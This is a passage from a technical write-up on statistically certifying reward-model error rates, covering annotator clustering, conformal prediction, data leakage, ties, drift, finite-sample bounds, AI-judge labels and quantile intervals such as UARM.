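The design effect grows with cluster size, so annotators can matter more than prompts even when losses are much less correlated within an annotator than within a prompt. Suppose 20 annotators each label 100 pairs, and the correlation between losses on two pairs from one annotator is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95, so the 2,000 labels are equivalent to about 336 independent ones. If the same annotators label 20,000 pairs, this rises only to about 393, and it cannot exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400. If 200 annotators label ten pairs each, the 2,000 labels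 are equivalent to about 1,379 independent ones.

Evaluators can detect the problem by leaving out one annotator at a time and checking how much the error rate changes. Whether the problem matters depends on the claim. If the 20 annotators are a fixed panel whose judgements define the correct answer, randomly assigning independent pairs to them is enough. If the claim is about Welsh speakers in general, the sample contains only 20 of them, however many pairs they judge.

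If several annotators label the same prompts, the prompt and annotator clusters overlap, and taking one pair per prompt doesn't remove the correlation within each annotator's labels. The easiest fix is to give each annotator a separate random set of prompts. Each annotator's labels then form one cluster that doesn't overlap with the others, and the evaluator can use one average per annotator.

### Conformal prediction with clustered data

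An evaluator who wants prediction intervals for ratings can use all the clustered labels without estimating a correlation. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) introduced several conformal methods for such data. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, developed another, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP). It assumes that the joint distribution stays the same if we reorder the clusters or reorder the cases within a cluster. With annotators as clusters and K of them in the calibration sample, it works as follows:

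1. Compute the gap between the predicted and actual rating for each labelled response.
2. Give each annotator a total weight of 1/(K + 1), and divide it equally among that annotator's gaps.
3. Put the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) on an infinite gap, which stands for the new annotator.
4. Find the smallest gap at which the weight of all gaps up to that size reaches 1 − α. The interval is the prediction plus or minus this gap.

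The interval contains a new annotator's first rating with probability at least 1 − α. If no two gaps are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). This guarantee is marginal, and the number of annotators limits its usefulness. With eight annotators and α = 0.1, the finite gaps have a total weight of 8/9, which is less than 0.9, so the interval is infinite however many responses each person rated.

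Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three of the earlier methods in simulations with a target coverage of 80%, using half of the clusters for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 20 clusters of 2 | Coverage, 100 clusters of 5 | Interval width, 100 clusters of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling the clusters' distributions | 76.6% | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Conformal prediction within and then across clusters | 89.4% | 96.3% | 6.34 |
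| One random case per cluster | 81.8% | 80.5% | 3.85 |

Pooling leaves out the weight on an infinite gap, so its coverage falls below the target when there are few clusters. Applying conformal prediction twice is valid but makes the intervals much too wide. Taking one case per cluster gives good coverage on average, but the coverage varies more between samples than it does with HCP. With 100 clusters, the standard deviation of coverage was about 5.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for HCP.

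*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends HCP to use ratings that the new annotator has already given, which HCP cannot do. It uses some of those ratings to adjust the prediction to the annotator and the rest for calibration. Its guarantee requires that the number of cases an annotator rates be unrelated to the cases or their ratings, which fails if the annotators who label the most are also the most careless. HCP allows such a relationship, as long as the new annotator comes from the same population as the others.

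### Overlap with training data

If the training data include some of the held-out cases, the measured error rate will usually be too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several known overlaps, including one between the preference dataset UltraFeedback and the TruthfulQA benchmark. Researchers found them by searching for shared runs of eight words.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found matches of this kind between their training prompts and 673 prompts in the first RewardBench. When they removed the matching pairs from the worst-affected source and retrained two reward models, the average scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. They suspect that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. The overlap probably did not inflate these scores, but the search compared only prompts, and shared responses and labels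 would be a more serious problem.

A reward model starts from a language model that may have been trained on the test, so removing test items from the preference data is not enough. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model that answered one test question and then wrote out the next four in order, with their solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. The safest approach is to collect new prompts after the developer has finalized the reward model, and to keep them private.

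If a held-out sample is meant to represent real use, deleting every prompt that matches the training data can skew it toward unusual prompts. Many people send the same popular requests, so a properly drawn sample will contain some prompts that also occur in the training data. Instead of deleting every match, the evaluator should use sources and dates to check whether a particular held-out record went into training.

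This check is often impossible with a public benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every detected leaked example as wrong and keeps the test set the same size. This is a cautious choice for an upper bound on the error rate, but it doesn't help with undetected leaks.

### Choosing the model or the loss on the same sample

A held-out sample also stops being held out when the developer uses it to choose between reward models. Suppose 20 reward models all have a true error rate of 15% and make independent mistakes on 500 pairs. The lowest measured error rate will be about 12% on average. A 95% upper bound falls below the true error rate at most 5% of the time for a model chosen in advance, but for the model with the lowest measured rate this can happen up to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of the time. Real reward models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove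 it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared eight training losses by their RewardBench scores, which ranged from 87.6 to 93.8, and found the standard Bradley–Terry loss best. They later reached 96.8 by refining the data, but said it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. Such caution is appropriate for any score that has guided development. The same bias arises if the evaluator looks at the results before deciding which errors count, how to divide the groups, or how to treat ties.

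A reward model that does clearly better on the reused sample than on a new one is a warning sign. The simplest fix is to split the labelled data in two, make every choice using one part, and compute the bound once on the other. The developer can also keep a single sample and correct for the number of candidates, with the same kind of correction as for several groups. In either case, if the results influence the next version of the reward model, that version needs a new sample or a further correction.

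### Ties and disagreements

Many evaluations drop the pairs on which people have no clear preference. *DualEval* (2026) reports the accuracy of two reward models only on pairs with a decisive human winner. On 376 general prompts, the models chose the winner 74.2% and 59.6% of the time. These figures are valid for such pairs, but they do not describe all the pairs a reward model scores, because no one can filter out the unclear pairs before people have judged them.

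The difference can be large. Suppose annotators label 1,000 pairs and call 200 of them ties, and the reward model misranks 80 of the other 800.

| Treatment of the 200 ties | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 10% |
| Count each as half an error | 18% |
| Count each as an error | 28% |

The last figure is an upper limit on how often the reward model would disagree with a forced choice, and it requires no assumption about the missing answers. The middle figure depends on the assumption that forced choices on tied pairs would be coin flips.

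An evaluator who records how many pairs went out for labelling can easily detect the problem, because the final sample will be smaller. The evaluator can fix it by keeping every pair and deciding in advance how much loss to assign to a tie. Keeping every pair matters even more when comparing groups. If annotators agree less often on Welsh responses than on English ones, dropping disagreements removes more of the hard Welsh cases and makes the Welsh error rate look lower than it is.

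### Drift over time

Prompts and labelling habits change after the evaluator has drawn the sample, and so does the policy, especially if developers train it against the reward model. This drift shows up as an error rate that rises or falls with the date of the case. Random splits hide it because they mix old and new cases in both parts. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with Australian electricity data. When the researchers processed the data in time order, standard 90% intervals covered only 85.2% of the values. After they shuffled the data, coverage was 89.9%.

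Drawing a new sample is the best repair. If that is not possible, the evaluator can give recent cases more weight. Barber and colleagues use weights w₁, …, wₙ between 0 and 1, which the evaluator must fix without looking at the data. Their theorem is

The interval contains the next label with probability at least 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the future case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the future case swapped. R lists the gaps between predictions and labels. The total-variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. The theorem holds at every sample size and for any joint distribution. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and no coverage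 is lost.

When the cases are independent, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the future case. If all the weights are equal and each distance is at most 0.03, intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% still have at least 84% coverage.

With weights of 0.99^(n+1−i), each newer case reduces an older case's influence by 1%. If the distribution changed abruptly 200 cases ago and has been stable since, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percentage points. If the change was 500 cases ago, the loss is at most 0.7 points. But these weights add up to less than 100 however much data the evaluator has, so the intervals tend to be wider and less stable. In simulations with gradual drift, weighting raised coverage from 83.8% to 88.8%, against a target of 90%.

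This bound can rarely be computed for text. Almost every open-ended prompt and response is unique, so two samples share hardly any texts even when they come from the same distribution. A classifier that can tell old texts from new ones gives a lower limit on the distance, but the bound needs an upper limit. The distance between lists of gaps can be much smaller, because it ignores changes that do not affect the reward model's errors. But measuring the gaps requires labels from the future period, and an evaluator who has enough of those labels can calibrate on them directly.

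Choosing the weights from the data does not solve this. The distances then have to be conditional on the weights, and *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that these distances cannot be computed from a single stream. Barber and colleagues advise using the method when there is some prior reason to think the loss of coverage is small. The theorem explains why mild drift reduces coverage only slightly, but it doesn't give evaluators of reward models a coverage figure they can publish.

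### Tests of exchangeability

Tests can show that data are not exchangeable. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes tests called conformal test martingales, which work like a series of bets. For a reward model that predicts ratings, the test could run as follows:

1. Take the labelled cases in the order in which they arrived, and measure the gap between prediction and rating for each.
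2. For each new case, compute a p-value, the share of cases so far with a larger gap, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a capital of 1. Before each p-value, choose a non-negative function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and multiply the capital by f(p).
4. Reject exchangeability if the capital reaches 100.

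If the cases are exchangeable, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. With f(p) = 1.5 − p, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The capital therefore tends to grow if the reward model's errors are getting larger.

Straight-line bets like this one are common, but they can miss other changes. Suppose some responses become much easier to score and others much harder, so that p-values of 0.1 and 0.9 become equally frequent. Each pair of such values multiplies the capital by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so the capital shrinks even though the distribution has changed. Hallberg Szabadváry uses curved betting functions that can detect changes in spread and skewness. Some tests, including those in *Testing exchangeability* (2021) and *Testing exchangeability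 by pairwise betting* (2023), do not use conformal p-values.

A test that detects no drift does not establish exchangeability, because the drift may be too small for the sample size or may not affect the quantity that the test measures. Shuffling the data first makes the test pointless, since a random permutation makes any dataset exchangeable (*Retrain or not retrain*, 2021). An evaluator who downloads a shuffled benchmark therefore can't use such a test to learn how the data changed during collection.

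These tests also compare labelled cases only with each other. If every label comes from the same unrepresentative annotator, or every prompt from the same curated list, the sample can pass and still differ greatly from the cases the reward model will score. Comparing the held-out prompts and responses with unlabelled ones from real use can reveal some of these differences, but not whether other people would have given the same labels. That depends on how the evaluator recruited and instructed the annotators.

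## Bounding the error rate of a fixed reward model in one group

Suppose an evaluator has drawn 500 independent preference pairs from one group, such as Welsh prompts, and the reward model misranks 60 of them. The sample error rate is 12%, but the true rate in the group, R, may be higher. A guarantee requires only an upper confidence bound, a number U computed from the sample that is at least R with probability 1 − δ, and the evaluator can compute it without a conformal method. The evaluator must first account for any dependence between pairs, and must choose the reward model and any cut-off without looking at these pairs. Bounds that must hold for several groups at once need a correction for multiple comparisons.

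### The exact binomial bound

The number of errors in n independent pairs follows a binomial distribution, so the evaluator can compute how surprising 60 or fewer errors would be at any true error rate. If R were 13%, about 28% of samples would contain so few. At 14% the figure is 11%, and at about 14.7% it is 5%. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is therefore 14.7%. In general, when there are k errors and k is less than n, U solves

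P(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = δ.

The bound falls below the true rate R only if the number of errors in the sample, k, is so small that P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) < δ. Let k* be the largest such k. The bound then fails exactly when the sample has k* or fewer errors, which by the definition of k* happens with probability below δ. This holds for every n and R.

This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval. Software computes it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and the one for the lower end. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is higher, at 15.2%. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) describes exact two-sided intervals that are often shorter, including one that divides δ optimally between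 the two sides. A one-sided bound already assigns all of δ to the upper side.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the same bound for an AI judge, which makes an error when it disagrees with the majority of human annotators. The paper counts only the cases on which the judge is confident, so n is the number of those cases.

### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that also applies to losses between 0 and 1. Let L̄ be the average loss in the sample. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

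P(R − L̄ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) · E[e^(sn(R − L̄))].

Because the cases are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors. A lemma of Hoeffding's limits each factor to e^(s²/8) when the loss lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

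R ≤ L̄ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 60 errors in 500 pairs, the margin is √(2.996 / 1000), or 5.5 percentage points, and the bound is 17.5%. The margin is the same whether the reward model makes 60 errors or none, because the lemma allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. At the observed error rate of 12%, the variance is only 0.106.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. For example, when the true rate is 17.5%, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of 60 or fewer errors to 5%. The exact probability is no higher, so the Clopper–Pearson bound cannot exceed 17.5%. For losses of 0 or 1, the only advantage of Hoeffding's bound is that it is easy to calculate by hand.

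### Losses between 0 and 1

Many of the losses described earlier are fractions, such as the average error over several pairs from one prompt or the half error counted for a tie. The binomial formula does not apply to such losses, and Hoeffding's bound is no tighter when they vary little.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the sample variance V:

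R ≤ L̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, which needs the true variance, and replaces that variance with an upper limit estimated from the sample. Each step can fail, so the formula contains 2/δ instead of 1/δ. The last term shrinks quickly as n grows but is large in small samples. For 60 errors in 500 pairs, it adds 1.7 percentage points, which brings the bound to 17.7%, slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

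A newer option is a bound based on a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. It works as follows:

1. Add one loss of 1, the worst possible value, to the n observed losses.
2. Give the n + 1 values random weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, with every such combination equally likely, and compute the weighted average.
3. Repeat this many times. The bound is the value that a share 1 − δ of the weighted averages stay below.

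For losses of 0 or 1, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For other losses, its validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. Ming and colleagues show that in large samples the resulting interval is as narrow as the usual normal one, even though its guarantee holds at every sample size. They also construct valid intervals that are shorter for some samples, but the gain is too small to matter in typical applications.

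The choice of bound can decide whether extra labels help at all. Take the earlier design with 250 prompts and eight pairs per prompt, where a correlation of 0.2 between losses gives the averages 0.3 times the variance of a single loss. If the error rate in the sample is 12%, the 95% upper bounds are:

| Data | Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | Exact binomial | 15.9% |
| Average of eight pairs | Hoeffding | 19.7% |
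| Average of eight pairs | Empirical Bernstein | 18.5% |
| Average of eight pairs | Gaffke | About 14.4% |

The evaluator would get a tighter bound by discarding seven of every eight labels than by applying either of the older bounds for averages to all of them. The Gaffke figure depends slightly on the distribution of the averages, taken here to be beta-binomial.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared two-sided 95% intervals for the mean loss when each loss is 0, ½ or 1, as when ties count as half an error. With 30 cases, the average width was 0.268 for Gaffke's interval, 0.323 for a betting interval from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), 0.470 for Hoeffding's interval and 0.847 for the empirical Bernstein interval. Student's t interval was slightly narrower than Gaffke's, at 0.251, but for some distributions it contained the true mean only 31%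 of the time. Abraham also provides software that computes the Gaffke endpoints in under a millisecond, without simulation.

### Zero failures and rare harms

If the reward model makes no errors in n cases, the exact bound has a simple form. The probability of a clean sample is (1 − R)^n, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n), and certifying a limit α requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 cases with no errors. At 95% confidence, U is approximately 3/n. The table gives the sample sizes needed when some errors occur, and the size that Hoeffding's bound would require even with no errors.

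| Limit to certify | No errors | One error | Five errors | No errors, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10,511 | 1,497,867 |

A limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many cases with the exact bound and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's.

These are the smallest samples that can certify the 1% limit, and a good reward model may still fail. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. A plan with 1,049 cases and up to five allowed errors raises its chance of passing to 57%. The evaluator has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose the evaluator starts with 299 cases and, if there is exactly one error, continues to 473 and passes the model if there are no more. A reward model with a true error rate of exactly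 1% then passes 7.6% of the time, although it would pass at most 5% of the time under either plan alone.

A small group may have too few cases to establish a given error limit, even if the model makes no errors. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, apply the zero-failure rule to software that checks videos of gallbladder surgery. They sought to limit the rate of false approvals on disputed videos, which one of three experts judged safe and the other two did not. Establishing a 10% limit at 90% confidence requires at least 22 such videos, but the development part of one public dataset has only 20. In their own final test, the software wrongly approved 2 of 39 disputed videos, or 5%, with a 95% upper bound of 15%.

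Rare harms make the problem worse. After 299 cases with no errors, the bound still allows nearly 10,000 errors per million comparisons. Suppose the harm is preferring a response that recommends a dangerous drug dose, and 1% of Welsh prompts ask about doses. A random sample of 2,995 Welsh prompts would include only about 30 of them. If the model makes no errors on those 30, its error rate on dosing prompts could still be as high as 9.5%.

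Sampling dosing prompts directly requires far fewer cases. If the evaluator samples 299 of them and finds no errors, it can certify an error rate below 1% on this topic. Since the topic makes up 1% of Welsh prompts, such errors affect less than 0.01% of all Welsh prompts. A random sample of all Welsh prompts would need 29,956 cases without an error to reach the same limit. This reduction depends on knowing the topic's share of Welsh prompts. If the evaluator estimates that share from data, the estimate needs its own upper bound, which uses part of δ.

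Label errors also limit how low an error rate an evaluator can certify. If annotators pick the wrong response on 1% of pairs at random, even a perfect reward model has only a 5% chance of showing no apparent errors on 299 pairs. For error rates below about 1%, checking the labels may be a better use of the budget than collecting more. Apparent successes need rechecking as well as apparent errors, because correcting only the errors would bias the error count downwards.

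### The gap between two groups

The evaluator can bound the gap between two groups by computing an interval [L, U] for each. If both intervals contain the true rates, then

|R_g − R_h| ≤ max(U_g − L_h, U_h − L_g).

Two ordinary 95% intervals are enough for a 95% bound on the gap between two groups' error rates. Whichever group has the higher rate, the bound can fail only if that group's upper limit is too low or the other group's lower limit is too high. Each has probability at most 2.5%, so the bound fails with probability at most 5%, even if the samples are dependent.

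Suppose the reward model misranks 60 of 500 English pairs and 30 of 200 Welsh pairs. The exact intervals are 9.3% to 15.2% for English and 10.4% to 20.7% for Welsh. The observed gap is 3 points, but the certified limit on the gap is 20.7 − 9.3 = 11.4 points. The usual large-sample interval for a difference ends at 8.7 points. It is narrower partly because it assumes the estimates are normally distributed, and partly because it accounts for how unlikely two independent samples are to be far off in opposite directions at once.

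These data cannot rule out a Welsh error rate 11 points above the English one, even though a standard test finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.28). The test is even less likely to detect a difference in a smaller sample. If the Welsh sample had only 20 pairs and the reward model misranked five, the observed Welsh error rate would be more than twice the English one, but the difference would still not be significant at the 5% level. The certified limit on the gap would be about 40 points.

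To claim that the error rates are nearly equal, an evaluator therefore has to state a tolerance τ and show that the upper bound on the gap is below it. This takes many labels: if the reward model misranks exactly 12% of pairs in both samples, the evaluator needs about 700 pairs per group to certify a gap of at most five percentage points with this method.

### Combining AI labels with human labels

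Cheap labels from an AI judge can differ from human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a smaller set of human labels to correct the difference. Let ℓ be the loss against the human label and ℓ′ the loss against the judge's label. The estimate of the error rate is

(average of ℓ′ over N pairs with AI labels) + (average of ℓ − ℓ′ over n pairs with both labels).

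On average, this estimate equals the true error rate measured against people, however bad the judge is. When N is large, the uncertainty comes mostly from the second term. If the judge nearly always agrees with people, ℓ − ℓ′ is nearly always zero and the correction is precise.

The main version of the method relies on the normal approximation, so its coverage is guaranteed only as both samples grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version valid at any sample size. It splits the failure probability between the terms, computes a finite-sample bound for each, and adds the bounds.

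Adding a judge's labels can improve the finite-sample bound much less than the large-sample one. Suppose the 500 human-labelled pairs again contain 60 errors, and the judge disagrees with people on 25 of the 500. In 3 of those 25 the judge sides with the reward model's wrong ranking, and in 22 it rejects a correct one. The judge also labels 50,000 other pairs and disagrees with the reward model on 7,900. The large-sample bound falls from 14.4% with human labels alone to 13.6% with both kinds. The finite-sample bound falls only from 14.7% to 14.3%, using Gaffke's method for the correction and giving the correction nine-tenths of the failure probability. The correction ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of an ordinary loss, and this wider range loosens the bound more in a small sample.

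A worse judge can increase the uncertainty. For a reward model with a 12% error rate, the table shows the number of human labels needed for the same large-sample precision, as a percentage of the number needed without a judge. It assumes unlimited AI labels and a judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. Multiplying ℓ′ by a factor ρ between 0 and 1 in both terms gives the judge less weight and keeps the estimate unbiased.

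| Judge disagrees with people on | Full weight (ρ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of pairs | 46% | 36% |
| 10% | 89% | 57% |
| 20% | 168% | 81% |
| 31.7% | 245% | 94% |

If the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model, the savings are smaller. A judge that always agrees with the reward model has a loss of zero on every pair and adds no information.

The last row matches a measurement on real preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human choices in a public dataset of 55,000 comparisons from the chatbot-rating site LMArena. Jung and colleagues found higher agreement for the older GPT-4-turbo (72% on chat responses and 76% on summaries), but they compared it with the majority choice of several annotators and left out ties. Newer judges may do better, though disagreement between people limits how well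 any judge can predict one user's choice. With agreement near 70%, AI labels will probably replace few human ones.

One response is to keep only some of the AI labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* selects them with a classifier trained to predict where the judge and people will agree. As with dropped ties, the evaluator still has to account for the removed pairs.

*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) lets the data determine the judge's weight while keeping the finite-sample guarantee. Its method, R-AutoEval+, uses a series of bets to test whether the risk is above α, similar to the exchangeability tests described earlier. With human labels only, the test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by 1 − λ(ℓ − α), where the stake λ depends only on earlier cases. For α =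 0.12 and λ = 0.2, a correct ranking multiplies the capital by 1.024 and a misranking by 0.824. If the true risk is above α, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the evaluator can certify that the risk is at most α as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ.

R-AutoEval+ divides the starting capital among several values of ρ and, for each value, replaces ℓ with the corrected estimate. Values that produce more evidence of a low risk end up with more of the capital. In a simulation with a true risk of 10% and a limit of 12%, most of the capital moved to ρ near 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, and near 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time. When the judge was right 70% of the time, about the level GPT-5.2 reached on LMArena, the capital moved to ρ = 0, so the method relied on human labels alone.

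The guarantee against wrongly certifying a risky model holds at every sample size, but Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels than the alternatives only in the limit as δ approaches zero. They tested the method on choosing compressed language models and prompts, not on reward models.

Studies on preference data often have very few human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests its estimators on three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 human comparisons each, but treats only a random tenth as labelled, which leaves 41 to 49 labels per pair. A reward model with no errors on 49 labels would have an exact 95% upper bound of 5.9% on its error rate. Any method that gives a much lower bound from so few human labels must also rely on the LLM judge or on an approximation.

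## Conformal intervals for scores and conformal sets for preferences

A binomial bound limits how often a reward model errs across a group, but not how far the next response's score might be from its human rating. Conformal prediction gives an interval around each score, or a set of possible answers for each preference pair, and controls how often that interval or set misses the human label. The earlier example, where the interval was the score plus or minus the largest of nine gaps, used the fewest ratings with which the method can reach 90% coverage.

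### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the developer trains the reward model on one part of the labelled data and the evaluator calibrates on another. For ratings, it works as follows:

1. Fix the reward model r and draw n calibration responses with human ratings s₁, …, sₙ.
2. Compute a misfit for each response, a number that grows as the rating fits the prediction less well. The simplest choice is eᵢ = |r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − sᵢ|.
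3. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest misfit. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
4. For a new response, report the interval from r(x, y) − q to r(x, y) + q.

With 100 calibration responses and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 90.9, so q is the 91st smallest misfit.

The proof of marginal coverage needs only the rank of the new misfit, eₙ₊₁. The interval contains the new rating exactly when eₙ₊₁ ≤ q, which happens exactly when eₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 misfits. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, eₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so

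P(the interval contains the new rating) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so without ties the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument requires no assumptions about the quality of the reward model, and it works for any misfit formula that the evaluator fixes before seeing the calibration ratings.

### Coverage for one calibration sample

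The proof averages over calibration samples, but an evaluator has only one. To find the coverage that a single sample gives, replace each misfit by the share of the population with a smaller misfit. If the draws are independent and the misfits continuous, these shares are uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the finished interval is the k-th smallest of them. It therefore follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For α = 0.1:

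| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank k | 91 | 901 |
| Distribution of the coverage | Beta(91, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Range for the middle 90% of samples | 84.8% to 94.5% | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| Samples with coverage between 88% and 92% | About 50% | About 96% |

*Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 calibration cases because of the last figure, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also describes 1,000 as enough for most purposes. In simulations with 100 cases, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found that coverage varied too much for the marginal bounds to be a useful guide to a particular model's coverage.

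A larger sample brings the coverage closer to 90%, but nearly half of all samples of either size still give less than 90%. An evaluator who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can set the limit at a higher rank, the 96th smallest misfit out of 100 or the 916th out of 1,000. This widens the interval, much more so for the small sample, where only four misfits may exceed the limit.

### Intervals whose width depends on the response

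The interval r ± q has the same width for every response, so it will be too wide for a short factual answer that everyone rates alike and too narrow for a poem that divides its readers. Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, lets the width vary. The developer trains a model to predict two quantiles of the rating, for example the 5th percentile, L(x, y), and the 95th, U(x, y).

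Training uses the pinball loss, which weights predictions that are too low differently from predictions that are too high. For the 95% quantile, a rating one point above the prediction adds 0.95 to the loss, and a rating one point below adds 0.05. The total loss is lowest when about 95% of ratings lie below the prediction.

These quantiles are only estimates, so the evaluator calibrates them with the misfit

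e = max(L(x, y) − s, s − U(x, y)).

The misfit is positive when the rating lies outside the predicted range and negative when it lies inside. The interval runs from L − q to U + q, where q is again the k-th smallest misfit. If q is 0.2, a predicted range of 3.8 to 4.4 becomes 3.6 to 4.6, and one of 1.5 to 4.5 becomes 1.3 to 4.7. If the original ranges were too wide, q is negative and every interval shrinks.

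The rank argument applies unchanged, so marginal coverage holds at every sample size. But this coverage is still an average over responses, so a narrow interval does not prove that an individual score is reliable.

### UARM: quantile intervals for a reward model

In June 2026, Pan and colleagues built a reward model of this kind, called UARM (Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling). It has K + 1 outputs, which estimate the quantiles of the rating at levels 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. The median serves as the score. Neighbouring quantiles enclose K gaps, each of which should contain the rating with probability 1/K, so ratings are dense where the gaps are narrow. Calibration works as follows:

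1. For each response and each m from 1 to K, find the shortest block of m neighbouring gaps.
2. Define the misfit of a calibration response as the smallest m whose block contains its rating.
3. Let m̂ be the k-th smallest misfit, with k as before.
4. For a new response, report its shortest block of m̂ gaps.

Pan and colleagues started from an open reward model and used helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF. They set aside 20% of each training split for calibration. UltraFeedback's scores come from an AI judge, so intervals calibrated on them cover the judge's scores, not people's.

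Their main results compare UARM with more than a dozen other methods. They measure the accuracy of each method's scores on the half of the test cases where its own uncertainty estimates are lowest. UARM came first on all three datasets. The share of variance in the ratings that its scores explained (R²) was 0.543 on HelpSteer (against 0.527 for the best alternative), 0.794 on UltraFeedback (against 0.770) and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF (against 0.955). The largest gain was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the mean squared error fell from 0.042 to 0.013.

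This table does not measure whether UARM's 90% intervals cover 90% of ratings. Dividing the width of every interval by 100 would leave the ranking and all these figures the same, although the intervals would then miss almost every rating. The comparison also mixes the quality of the scores with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because each method predicts its own scores and selects its own half of the cases. The results are still good evidence that UARM can pick out responses that it scores accurately, which is useful.

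The marginal theorem guarantees that coverage if the calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable. The proof also requires the blocks to be nested, meaning that the shortest block of m + 1 gaps always contains the shortest block of m. Nesting can fail when ratings have two peaks. Suppose K = 5 and the quantiles are 1, 1.3, 3.3, 3.8, 4.3 and 5. The shortest single gap is 1 to 1.3, but the shortest block of two gaps is 3.3 to 4.3. If the limit is m̂ = 2, the reported interval is 3.3 to 4.3, which excludes a rating of 1.2 even though its misfit is only 1. Estimated quantiles can have this shape even when the true distribution has a single peak. The evaluator can restore the finite-sample guarantee by reporting the shortest block of each size up to m̂ gaps, here 1 to 1.3 together with 3.3 to 4.3, and assigning an infinite misfit to any rating outside the outermost quantiles.

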